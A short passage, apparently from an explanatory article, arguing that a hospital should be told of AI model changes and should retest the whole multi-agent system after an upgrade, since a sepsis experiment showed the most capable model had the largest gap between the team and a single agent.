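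The hospital also needs notice of changes to the model, as it does with the sepsis tool. It should then retest the whole system, even if the new model scores better on its own. In the sepsis experiment, the most capable model had the largest gap between the team and the single agent, so an upgrade that improves one agent could make the team less safe.
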